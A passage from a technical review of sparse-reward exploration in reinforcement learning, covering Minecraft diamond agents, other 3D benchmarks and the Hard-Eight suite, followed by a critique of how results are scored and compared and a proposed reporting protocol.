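(1/2)⁶⁰,

or about one in 10¹⁸. At 20 decisions per second, such an agent would need an average of 3.7 billion years in front of the tree.

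As with holding a key in Hard-Eight, the odds depend heavily on the agent's habits. An agent that attacked 90% of the time would choose attack for all 60 decisions about once in 560 attempts. But when Baker and colleagues trained an agent from scratch with a reward for every item, it earned almost nothing. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which is easier than felling a tree, but it never learned to collect logs reliably.

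So a task that rewards every stage can still have a sparse-reward problem within the first stage. Researchers have worked around this by changing the controls or by starting the agent from human play.

### The MineRL competitions

The MineRL organisers ran the diamond contest in 2019, 2020 and 2021. They simplified crafting so an agent could make an item with a single action instead of dragging materials around a menu. They also supplied more than 60 million steps (over 800 hours) of recorded human play.

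*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that each agent could train for only 8 million frames, about 110 hours of play. The organisers banned hand-written behaviour and trained the finalists' agents themselves, from random weights and with new textures on the blocks.

No team got a diamond in 2019. The winning agent averaged 61.61 points. Like R2D3, it kept human demonstrations in a separate buffer, but it changed the share of demonstrations used during training. The runner-up trained only on the demonstrations and scored 42.41. The best-known attempt without human data came ninth with 7.87 points, about what an agent would earn for a log, planks and a stick. With so little practice allowed, learning from demonstrations worked far better than trial and error. The top nine teams all reduced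 the number of actions their agents could choose from.

In 2021 the organisers added an open track with almost no restrictions, and two teams did well in both tracks. Team X3 scored 76.97 under the strict rules and 442.38 in the open track. Team WinOrGoHome scored 22.97 under the strict rules and 645.55 in the open track, where it got a diamond in 21 of its 100 test episodes.

WinOrGoHome's open-track agent learned with PPO, which explores by choosing actions at random from its policy. Kanervisto and colleagues do not mention demonstrations when describing it. The team instead designed 20 useful actions, blocked some when they made no sense, and wrote a more detailed reward to guide the agent through the chain. The agent also trained on 2.5 billion frames, about 300 times the strict track's limit, so the rules on hand-written knowledge explain only part of the difference.

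Diamonds contributed 215 points to the agent's average score of 645.55. Even if the agent had collected every item except the iron pickaxe and the diamond in all 100 episodes, it would have needed an iron pickaxe in at least 55 of them to reach that average. It therefore failed to find a diamond in most of the episodes in which it had the tool to mine one.

X3's open-track agent relied even more on its designers. The team wrote rules for every stage except chopping trees, which the agent learned from human play. The agent got diamonds in 10% of episodes, but this is hardly evidence about exploration, since the program contained the whole sequence of stages from the start.

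### Learning habits from video

Baker and colleagues kept the ordinary controls and tried to teach the agent to play as people do. Minecraft videos are plentiful online, but they do not record which keys the player pressed. The team therefore paid people to play while a program logged their actions, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. The team then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, selected from 270,000 hours, and trained an agent on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

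With cloning alone, the agent chopped trees, made planks and built 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. The team then trained it further by reinforcement learning in ten-minute episodes, with a reward for each item up to a diamond pickaxe, and compared three starting points for this training.

| Starting point | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
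| Untrained network | Almost no reward |
| Network cloned from general video | Iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| The same network, also cloned from videos of the start of a game | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamond in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

Skilled players with the same ten minutes got an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, a diamond in 15% and a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

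All three agents had milestone rewards, so the differences come from the video. The agent that stopped at furnaces also shows how one subgoal with a near-zero chance of success blocks all the later ones in a chain of milestones. Baker and colleagues think this agent was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. The extra videos may have made smelting itself more likely, or may only have got the agent to the furnace more often.

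Training can also erase an agent's pretrained skills before they earn any reward. While the agent is learning to chop wood, for example, it gets no reward for knowing how to use a furnace, and it may forget how. The team therefore penalised the agent for departing from its pretrained behaviour. Without the penalty, it got no further than making crafting tables.

Pretraining took nine days on 720 graphics processors, and reinforcement learning used the equivalent of 22 years of play. R2D3 learned Baseball from 27 minutes of recordings, but those recordings showed the exact task, in a room that changed little, and included the player's actions.

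### DreamerV3: no human data, easier controls

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained an agent, DreamerV3, that found a diamond without using any human play. Like the earlier version of Dreamer that Pasukonis and colleagues tested in Memory Maze, DreamerV3 practises inside a learned world model. In each of the ten training runs, it found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor.

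DreamerV3 has no novelty reward. It explores through randomness in its choice of actions, and a small training bonus keeps that randomness from disappearing. This kind of exploration alone almost never completes a long chain of steps, so the rewards and the altered rules matter a great deal.

The agent earns 1 point for each of the twelve items. It also gains 0.01 for each heart of health it regains and loses 0.01 for each heart it loses. The paper calls these rewards sparse, and they are far apart in time, but they mark every stage of the chain. The team also made blocks break faster, because an agent that samples its actions at random could not learn to hold a button for hundreds of steps. Crafting takes one action, as in MineRL.

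*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, lists further changes. The program holds the jump key down for 200 milliseconds because a shorter press does not trigger a jump. The agent also sees the largest number of each item it has held so far in the episode, so it can tell which milestones it has passed. The team removed the original environment's rule that ended the episode as soon as the diamond ore broke, sometimes before the agent had picked up the diamond.

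Milestone rewards help DreamerV3 explore, and they also shorten the delay between its actions and their rewards. Its discount factor is 0.997, the same as R2D3's. Human players need about 24,000 actions to get a diamond with the ordinary controls, so a reward of 1 for the diamond is worth about 5 × 10⁻³² at the start. Even if the easier controls cut the number of actions to 2,400, it would be worth only 0.0007. If only the diamond were rewarded, an agent that found one by luck would still have almost no incentive to chop the first tree. A reward for the log solves this because the agent collects it soon after it starts chopping.

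The team also trained three other agents under the same rules. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points per episode, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow (an improved DQN) and 5.1 for PPO. Some of the other three reached the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. DreamerV3's lead comes from its learning method, since all four agents had the same rewards and controls. Under these rules, even PPO got about five items per episode, while the untrained agent in Baker and colleagues' experiment could not reliably get one with ordinary controls.

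At the end of training, DreamerV3 got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. All ten runs found at least one diamond, which is compatible with such a low rate because each run had at least 2,800 episodes of up to 30 minutes. Even with a 0.1% chance per episode, a run would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. The result shows that DreamerV3 could discover the whole chain under these rules, but it had not yet learned to repeat the last step reliably.

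### Dreamer 4: no practice in the game

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) instead trained an agent, Dreamer 4, without any practice in the game. It uses the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and learns only from 2,541 hours of recordings from the VPT project's paid players.

Training has three stages. A world model first learns to predict the next images in the recordings from the player's actions. The same network then learns to predict which action a player would take on a given task, and whether the task is complete. Finally, the agent practises inside the world model. It starts from a recorded situation, acts in the predicted images and receives the predicted rewards.

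Starting from recordings lets the agent skip most of the chain. If a recording shows a player who already has an iron pickaxe, the agent can practise looking for diamonds from that point without first making the pickaxe. Choi and colleagues' robots also benefited from starting near the end of a demonstration, but they needed a simulator that could restore saved states. Dreamer 4 needs only the images, provided its world model predicts well enough. In one test, a person playing inside the model's predictions completed 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model.

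The designers also supply the order of the chain. During testing, a program gives the agent 25 instructions in order, such as mining ten logs and then making 20 planks, and moves to the next when the agent finishes one. Hafner and colleagues also trained two agents without instructions, which shows how much the instructions matter. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 one-hour episodes in which each agent got an item. The agents in the first five rows only imitate the recordings, while Dreamer 4 also practises inside its world model.

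| Agent | Log | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no instructions | 71.4 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| World model, no instructions | 92.6 | 38.4 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| From scratch | 97.3 | 53.8 | 26.5 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 98.5 | 76.7 | 46.3 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| World model | 99.6 | 89.4 | 62.9 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
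| Dreamer 4 | 99.1 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The agent built on the world model got an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with instructions, compared with 0.1% without them. Practice inside the model then raised this to 29.0%. At least up to the iron pickaxe, knowing what to do next made a much bigger difference than practice, and the agent got that knowledge from the instructions instead of having to discover it.

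Dreamer 4 is by far the weakest at the last step, finding a diamond, which it did in about 2.4% of the episodes in which it had made an iron pickaxe. When it succeeded, it took 20.7 minutes on average, about as long as an experienced player. Its short memory may be a handicap. The network can look back only 9.6 seconds, so an agent searching underground could easily forget which tunnels it has already explored. Hafner and colleagues list long-term memory among the improvements they want to make.

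The Dreamer 4 paper also reports that Dreamer 4 beats the VPT agent trained only by imitation, with 100 times less data. That figure counts all 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues collected for VPT. Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less data than the 70,000 hours left after selection. The hours are not quite equivalent, because Dreamer 4's recordings also included the real actions.

The four agents that reached a diamond by learning most of the chain each had a different kind of help.

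| Agent | Human play | Practice in the game | What the designers supplied | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome, open track | None mentioned | About 35,000 hours | 20 special actions, detailed rewards | 21% |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | About 70,000 hours of video, plus 1,962 hours with actions | About 194,000 hours | A reward for each item | Almost 20% |
| DreamerV3 | None | About 1,400 hours | A reward for each item, faster block breaking, simple crafting | 0.4% |
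| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours with actions | None | Rewards for 20 tasks, a list of instructions | 0.7% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the agents, because episodes lasted between 10 and 60 minutes and the controls differed. None of the four had to find the diamond with only a single reward at the end. DreamerV3's setup comes closest to testing exploration, because the agent had to learn on its own how to get each item. But it could work on one item at a time, which an agent in Baseball cannot do.

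### Distance, floors and food

A reward can also be rare simply because it is far away. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues tested the novelty reward ICM on a navigation task in ViZDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom. The agent moves through nine rooms joined by corridors and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a vest. In the hardest version, it starts about 350 steps from the vest and has 2,100 steps to reach it.

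A walker that takes each step in a new random direction typically ends up only about 46 steps from its starting point after 2,100 steps. An agent that randomly turns and walks forward moves slightly differently, but the walls slow its progress further. In this version, the agent without a novelty reward never reached the vest, while the agent with ICM reached it in most runs. The task has no keys, tools or objects to carry, so an agent that seeks out new places will eventually find the reward. It therefore tests the kind of exploration that Navigate Cubes requires.

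Obstacle Tower gets harder as the agent climbs. Its sparse version gives 1 point for each completed floor. The early floors require little more than finding the exit, and later ones add locked doors, keys and puzzles. An agent can therefore get its first rewards by wandering, and it learns to move and open doors before it needs a key. The score also shows roughly how far the agent got. Exploration remains a problem on difficult floors, because the agent gets no reward there until it reaches the exit.

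A denser version adds small rewards for opening doors, picking up keys and solving puzzles. Even with these, Juliani and colleagues found that their agents did much worse than people. Rainbow coped somewhat with unfamiliar towers, but it did worse than the weakest human player. They left open whether any method could do well with the sparse reward. Since the agents struggled even with the small rewards, poor exploration was probably not their only problem.

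*Avalon* (2022) has 20 tasks that share the same reward, controls and world rules but differ in the worlds they generate. In each task the agent has to survive in a procedurally generated landscape, mainly by finding and eating food. One task may put food within reach, while another puts it across difficult terrain or requires the agent to hunt.

In *Avalon*, an agent that has learned to eat in an easy world already knows what to look for in a harder one. Hard-Eight also uses the same large apple in all its tasks, but it has no easy task where the apple is within reach, so an agent may never learn that eating the apple gives a reward. *Avalon*'s easier tasks can teach this without an extra reward for each step of the harder ones. *Avalon*'s tasks were still difficult for the agents its developers tested, although people find them fairly trivial.

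These designs separate some of the difficulties that Hard-Eight combines. The ViZDoom task makes the reward distant but requires little skill with objects. Obstacle Tower starts with short chains, and *Avalon* lets an agent learn the value of food before food becomes hard to get. A designer could investigate why an agent fails at Baseball in a similar way, for example by first training it in a room where the apple is in plain view. If the agent then learned to open the door much sooner, part of the original difficulty would have been that it did not know what to look for.

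### Agents that already know what a key is for

All of this assumes an agent that starts with no information about keys, trees or food. Models pretrained on text, images or video start with some, so they may not need to discover by chance that a key opens a door.

In Hafner and colleagues' comparison, Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11.2% of episodes after further training on the Minecraft recordings. A network that learned from the recordings alone made one in 0.6%. Gemma 3's general knowledge, or its ability to recognise what is in an image, clearly helped.

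The agent built on the world model did better still, with 16.9%, although Gemma 3 was pretrained on far more data. Knowledge of how this game responds to a mouse may matter more than general knowledge of the world. But the comparison is uneven, because the world model was trained on all the recordings and Gemma 3 only on the parts where a player completed one of the tasks.

Gemma 3's agent made about 112 iron pickaxes in 1,000 episodes but found no diamonds. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the agent was worse than Dreamer 4 at finding diamonds once it had an iron pickaxe. If it had been equally good at that step, it would still have had about a 6% chance of finding none.

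Pretraining on text can also help in ways unrelated to knowledge of the game. One MineRL team in 2021 took GPT-2, an early language model, and trained it to imitate human play. It learned faster and scored higher than similar networks trained from scratch, though its score in the final round was only 14.35. The organisers had scrambled the action and inventory codes so that people couldn't read them. The model could hardly have used anything it had read about the game to interpret these codes, so its advantage probably came from a more general ability to process long sequences.

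Voyager, by contrast, uses a language model's knowledge directly. The model writes commands for a scripting program that engineers built for Minecraft, and the scripts carry out the movements. According to the 2023 version of the DreamerV3 paper, Voyager gets about as far along the chain of items as DreamerV3. But Voyager does not have to hold down a button 60 times in a row or learn by trial and error that it needs a furnace, so its success gives little information about exploration with basic controls.

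If such knowledge of sticks, balls and doors raised an agent's probability of completing each subgoal in Baseball from 0.05 to 0.5, the agent would succeed once in 128 episodes instead of once in 1.28 billion. The reward would be just as sparse, but the agent would receive it more than 150,000 times in 20 million episodes, and finding it would no longer be the main difficulty.

If an agent already knew what to do, the task would mostly test whether it could do it. In the Minecraft comparison, the agents with instructions did not have to work out the order of the steps, yet the one based on Gemma 3 still failed to make an iron pickaxe in almost nine episodes out of ten. In Baseball, an agent that knew it had to get the stick to the top of the plinth could still fail because the controls are awkward. Remember Sensor would still require the agent to remember a colour on the way down the hallway.

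The agent would also have to discover any rule it could not infer from general knowledge. Some of Hard-Eight's rules are easy to guess, such as the link between a key and a door, but others are less obvious. In Wall Sensor Stack, the door closes again when the key leaves the sensor, and in Drawbridge, a key disappears after one use. A pretrained agent might learn these rules quickly because it already understands the rest of the task, or it might keep trying to use keys in the usual way.

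Experimenters could separate prior knowledge from discovery by changing the rules. For example, one version of Wall Sensor could open the door when the figure touches the sensor with a key, and another only when the figure carries the key to the opposite corner of the room. If the movements were equally difficult, an agent that solved only the first version would probably have relied on what it already knew about keys. MineRL's scrambled codes serve a similar purpose by hiding what each action does. The organisers also changed the textures, which mainly tests whether the agent can recognise familiar things when they look different.

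Such controls matter especially in Minecraft, which Baker and colleagues chose partly because so many people post videos of it. A model trained on the internet has probably seen the recipe for an iron pickaxe many times. Hard-Eight's rooms are much less familiar, but the agents tested on the suite, from R2D3 to RECODE, all learned from scratch, so their scores don't measure how much a pretrained model would still have to discover.

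## Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

R2D3 and BYOL-Explore each matched or beat the average human score on four Hard-Eight tasks, and RECODE did so on five. These counts are not a reliable way to rank the agents, because the agents had different controls, amounts of training and kinds of help, and even the human averages changed between papers.

### The settings behind the scores

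H2O2 shares a column with the plain Muesli agent because Avila Pires and colleagues trained both in nearly the same way.

| | R2D3 | BYOL-Explore | RECODE | H2O2 and Muesli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with exploration | 100 demonstrations per task | Novelty reward | Novelty reward | No demonstrations or novelty reward |
| Agents | One per task | One for all eight | One per task | One for all eight |
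| Actions | List of 46 | Some from a list, some continuous | Not stated | Eight continuous, two on-off |
| Action repeat | 2 | Not stated | Not stated | 4 |
| Training | At least 10 billion steps per task | 10 billion frames in all, according to Saade and colleagues | No total in the text | No total in the text |
| Discount factor | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.97 to 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Runs | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Extra inputs | None | Written instruction for each task | None mentioned | None mentioned |
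| Wall Sensor Stack | Version with the bug | Version not stated | Version not stated | Version not stated |
| Main score | Average reward over training | Best score during training, human-normalised | Average reward, human-normalised | Average reward over training |

Each R2D3 run trained on one task for at least 10 billion steps, or 20 billion frames. BYOL-Explore trained a single agent on eight tasks for a total of 10 billion frames, or about 1.25 billion per task. R2D3 therefore trained on at least 16 times as many frames per task, which is easy to miss when "10 billion" is given for both agents. If BYOL-Explore used an action repeat of 4, as in the H2O2 experiments, it made about 310 million decisions per task, about 1/32 as many as R2D3.

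The written instruction probably gave BYOL-Explore little help. A network that has to learn words from scratch can at first use an instruction only to tell tasks apart, and the rooms already look different from one another. An agent built on a pretrained language model could learn much more from the same sentence, perhaps even that a key opens the door.

### One set of results, several summaries

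*BYOL-Explore* reports human-normalised scores:

(agent's score − random agent's score) / (human average − random agent's score).

In the clipped version, scores above 100% count as 100% and scores below zero count as zero. The table gives both versions for BYOL-Explore, using the 2022 human averages and assuming a random agent scores zero.

| Task | Human average, 2019 | Human average, 2022 | BYOL-Explore | Normalised | Clipped |
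|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw Across | 5.4 | 5.7 | 8.46 | 148.4% | 100% |
| Navigate Cubes | 7.9 | 7.8 | 10.00 | 128.2% | 100% |
| Baseball | 7.8 | 7.9 | 9.94 | 125.8% | 100% |
| Wall Sensor | 9.1 | 9.1 | 10.00 | 109.9% | 100% |
| Drawbridge | 12.3 | 12.3 | 11.38 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Wall Sensor Stack | 8.6 | 8.6 | 3.32 | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| Push Blocks | 9.1 | 8.4 | 1.86 | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Remember Sensor | 7.7 | 7.6 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |
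| Mean | | | | 83.2% | 69.2% |

The published means are 0.7 percentage points higher, at 83.9% and 69.9%. The gap almost certainly comes from the Remember Sensor task. The lowest percentiles in *BYOL-Explore* imply that the agent's score of 0.00 on that task counted as about 5.7%, which would follow if a random agent averaged about −0.46 because it sometimes crossed the penalty sensors. The same correction reproduces the published clipped means for RND, ICM and the plain V-MPO agent. An agent that stands still for the whole episode would therefore also score about 5.7% on Remember Sensor, although no agent has reliably learned the task.

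The median of the eight scores is 101.2%. The agent scores above the human average on four tasks, and *BYOL-Explore* describes its performance on five, including Drawbridge, as strong. So a paper could report the same results as 70%, 84% or 101% of human level, or as success on half of the suite or most of it.

The clipped mean is the most useful of these figures for a suite like this one, where the main question is which tasks an agent can do at all. Without clipping, a score above human level on one task can offset failure on another, and the maximum score is higher on tasks where people failed more often. An agent that always gets the apple scores 175% on Throw Across but only 110% on Wall Sensor. The median changes little with performance on the hardest tasks. If BYOL-Explore reached human level on Remember Sensor, its median would rise from 101.2% to 104.9%, while its clipped mean would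 rise from 69.9% to 81.7%.

The choice of summary statistic even changes which agent ranks first. With the same random score, RECODE's clipped mean of 69.3% is just below BYOL-Explore's, but its unclipped mean (86.7%) and median (107.2%) are higher.

Atari scores make comparison harder because they can go far above the human average. BYOL-Explore scored about 27 times the human average in Q*bert, and that one game accounts for about 270 percentage points of the method's ten-game mean of 661%. Saade and colleagues found that the unclipped average of their Atari results varied widely because of a bug in Q*bert that allows very high scores.

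### The best moment of training

Each BYOL-Explore score in the table is the highest the agent reached at any point in training. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the agent's real performance. For example, if an agent succeeds in 20% of its episodes throughout training and is measured 100 times, over 30 episodes each time, its best result will average about 40%, twice its real success rate. This doesn't affect the score of an agent that always succeeds or always fails, so the bias mainly inflates partial results such as the 1.86 on Push Blocks.

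*BYOL-Explore* also takes the maximum score separately for each task. The eight scores may therefore come from different points in training, and perhaps no single version of the network could achieve them all. An agent that learned a task and later forgot it would score the same as one that kept the skill.

In their demo-ratio experiment, Gulcehre and colleagues tested whether an agent succeeded in at least 75% of its last 25 episodes. Using the last episodes avoids picking the agent's best moment, but 25 episodes is a small sample. An agent with a true success rate of 70% would pass about a third of the time.

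Researchers were still using both approaches in 2025. *Langevin Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reports the maximum average return over 3 million training steps for tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the final average after 1 million steps for tasks from the same suite. A reader could not compare these numbers directly even if the tasks were the same.

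### What "superhuman" means here

The 2019 human averages come from the three demonstrators' 100 recordings of each task. If the large apple is worth 10 points, the average in six of the tasks gives the success rate, such as 78% for Baseball and 54% for Throw Across. The published standard deviations closely fit this reading.

In those six tasks, people and agents both get 10 points for succeeding, however long they take, so "superhuman" means only that the agent fails less often than the demonstrators did. An agent that succeeded in 60% of its episodes of Throw Across would be superhuman, but both it and the demonstrators would probably fail the 75% test that Gulcehre and colleagues used for their agents.

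The demonstrators also had to use awkward controls, while BYOL-Explore and H2O2 had continuous ones, so part of any advantage these agents have over people may come from the controls. Practised players with a comfortable controller might succeed nearly every time on most of these tasks. No agent could then beat them by much on score, and we would have to compare them on speed instead.

Five of the eight human averages changed between 2019 and 2022. Push Blocks fell from 9.1 to 8.4, Throw Across rose from 5.4 to 5.7, and three others changed by 0.1. *BYOL-Explore* does not explain the changes, and Saade and colleagues use the same figures. The 30 extra recordings of Throw Across could account for its new average if about 20 of them succeeded. For Push Blocks, a new set of 100 attempts could easily differ this much by chance.

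The discrepancy barely affects the overall result, since using the 2019 averages would lower BYOL-Explore's clipped mean by only 0.2 percentage points. It matters more when an agent scores close to the human average. In Drawbridge, RECODE with one-step features scored 12.41 against a human average of 12.30. The human scores had a standard deviation of 2.5, so an average over 100 attempts has a standard error of about 0.25. The agent's lead is less than half a standard error, too small to show that it was better than the demonstrators.

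### What three runs can show

On Hard-Eight, a run often either learns a task or fails completely, so three runs per agent give little information about any one task. If two agents are equally good and three of their six runs succeed, there is a 10% chance that all three successes belong to the same agent. With five runs each and five successes in total, the chance is 0.8%.

Error bars based on three runs can make results look more precise than they are. On Navigate Cubes, Saade and colleagues list 3.33 ± 5.33 for NGU with one-step features. One success and two failures would give exactly these numbers if the ± is a 95% interval that assumes a normal distribution. That interval starts at −2.00, although the task has no negative rewards. The usual correction for a sample of three widens it to ±14.3, which covers every possible score. The same correction widens RECODE's Push Blocks result from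 4.06 ± 2.14 to 4.06 ± 5.75, a range that includes the human average of 8.40.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend using a bootstrap to estimate how uncertain an overall score is. The bootstrap repeatedly draws a new random sample from the existing runs of each task and recalculates the score, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty. The paper also recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all the run scores and averages the rest. Outliers affect it less than they affect the ordinary mean, and it uses more of the data than the median does.

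*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* follows both recommendations. On a task in which a simulated dog has to trot, its agent SimbaV2 averaged 861, with an interval from 772 to 950, and another agent, MR.Q, averaged 877, with an interval from 845 to 898. The intervals overlap, so it is unsafe to rank the two agents by their averages.

The interquartile mean can miss progress on the hardest Hard-Eight tasks. *BYOL-Explore* does not list individual runs, but a rough interquartile mean of its eight task averages is 91.7%. This figure leaves out the agent's two worst tasks, Push Blocks and Remember Sensor, and its two best. It would not change if a new agent got its first few apples on Remember Sensor. The clipped mean with a bootstrap interval is a better choice here.

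### Borrowed baselines

Saade and colleagues compared RECODE with BYOL-Explore using scores from the earlier paper instead of running BYOL-Explore again. They trained a separate RECODE agent for each task, but the BYOL-Explore scores came from one agent trained on all eight. BYOL-Explore's single-task version, which did slightly better than the multi-task one, would have been a fairer comparison. Saade and colleagues also describe the BYOL-Explore scores as final performance, although the tables in *BYOL-Explore* give the best scores during training.

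The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the gap between their scores does not isolate the effect of the novelty reward. The comparison with NGU is much stronger evidence, because Saade and colleagues trained NGU themselves with the same base agent. Their multi-task test is also a closer comparison, because RECODE used V-MPO there, as BYOL-Explore had.

Research on Atari shows how much the base agent can matter. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues objected that earlier studies of novelty rewards had used different agents, training lengths and rules about randomness. They therefore added several of these rewards to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained every version for 200 million frames with sticky actions.

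In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with epsilon-greedy exploration did poorly, while agents with novelty rewards consistently reached 2,500 points. A count-based reward from 2016 matched the newer ones and reached 5,000. Taïga and colleagues report that each method scored higher than in its original paper, mostly because the original papers used weaker versions of DQN. A researcher who used the old scores as a baseline would have credited a new novelty reward with improvements that came from a better learning algorithm.

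The advantage did not carry over to other games. In five of six hard-exploration games, the novelty rewards did about as well as epsilon-greedy exploration, and in Gravitar, epsilon-greedy beat the other methods by a clear margin. In the easier games, the count-based rewards usually lowered the score, while RND and ICM only matched epsilon-greedy. *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), a later version of the study, warned that good results in a single domain may have given a misleading picture of progress.

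The 2019 study was limited because Taïga and colleagues tuned the novelty rewards only on Montezuma's Revenge and left out several techniques that had been important to RND's original score. Other researchers were already training agents for ten times as long, which might favour methods that need more time.

*BYOL-Explore* reports a similar result with a different base agent, V-MPO. On ten hard Atari games, V-MPO had a clipped mean of 63.4% alone and 57.4% with ICM. In Gravitar, it scored 13,541 points alone and 5,885 with RND.

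On Hard-Eight, by contrast, every novelty reward in that paper improved on plain V-MPO's clipped mean. The Atari results are therefore a poor guide to how much novelty rewards help in these 3D tasks. But V-MPO may be easy to improve, since Muesli made progress on six tasks without a novelty reward. Adding BYOL-Explore's or RECODE's reward to Muesli would be a harder test, but no published experiment does this.

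### Environment fixes and the cost of checking

Scores on Wall Sensor Stack depend on the version used, because of the bug in the original. Gulcehre and colleagues announced the fix in 2019, so the later teams probably used the corrected version, but none of them says so.

An independent group could settle questions like this by repeating the experiments, but all four papers come from DeepMind, and their author lists overlap. Saade, who led the RECODE paper, and Avila Pires, who led the H2O2 paper, both worked on BYOL-Explore first.

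Limited computing power affected even these teams. *BYOL-Explore* leaves out one planned comparison on Hard-Eight because it needed twice the memory, and computing limits also meant that the single-task agents were trained for less time than planned. When experiments need this much computing power, researchers are more likely to use few runs and borrow baselines, and it is hard for anyone else to check the results.

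### A reporting protocol

Researchers could make new results on Hard-Eight comparable by following these rules:

1. **Environment:** Name the version of the software container and confirm that it includes the fix to Wall Sensor Stack.
2. **Training:** Train one agent on all eight tasks for 10 billion frames in total. Report the action repeat and the number of decisions, and give scores at 1, 3 and 10 billion frames. Report single-task agents separately, with 1.25 billion frames per task.
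3. **Controls and inputs:** List every action and observation. Include at least one version of the agent with the original 46 actions, an action repeat of 2 and no written instruction.
4. **Comparison agent:** Train the same agent without the demonstrations or novelty reward, with the same settings and the same effort spent on tuning.
5. **Runs:** Use at least five runs per agent and publish the score of every run on every task.
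6. **Final test:** Stop training, then test the last version of the network on 100 new episodes of each task. Anyone who prefers to report the best version should choose it with one set of episodes and test it on another.
7. **Task results:** Give the average reward, the share of episodes in which the agent got the large apple, and the share in which it held an object. The last figure needs no access to the simulation, because the standard observations already include it.
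8. **Overall score:** Give the clipped mean with a bootstrap interval. Use the 2022 human averages and publish the random agent's score on each task.
9. **Human comparison:** Before calling an agent superhuman, compare it with practised players who use the same controls, and report success rates and completion times for both.

With 100 test episodes, the 95% margin of error for one run's success rate is at most about 10 percentage points. Five runs each of the agent and the comparison agent would need 100 billion frames. At the nearly 10,000 frames per second that one computer reached in DeepMind's Unity speed test, ten such computers would take about 12 days to simulate those frames, not counting training time for the networks.

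A group with less computing power could train single-task agents on only Navigate Cubes and Wall Sensor, which would cut the amount of simulation to a quarter. It should report the two scores separately because the tasks require different kinds of exploration.
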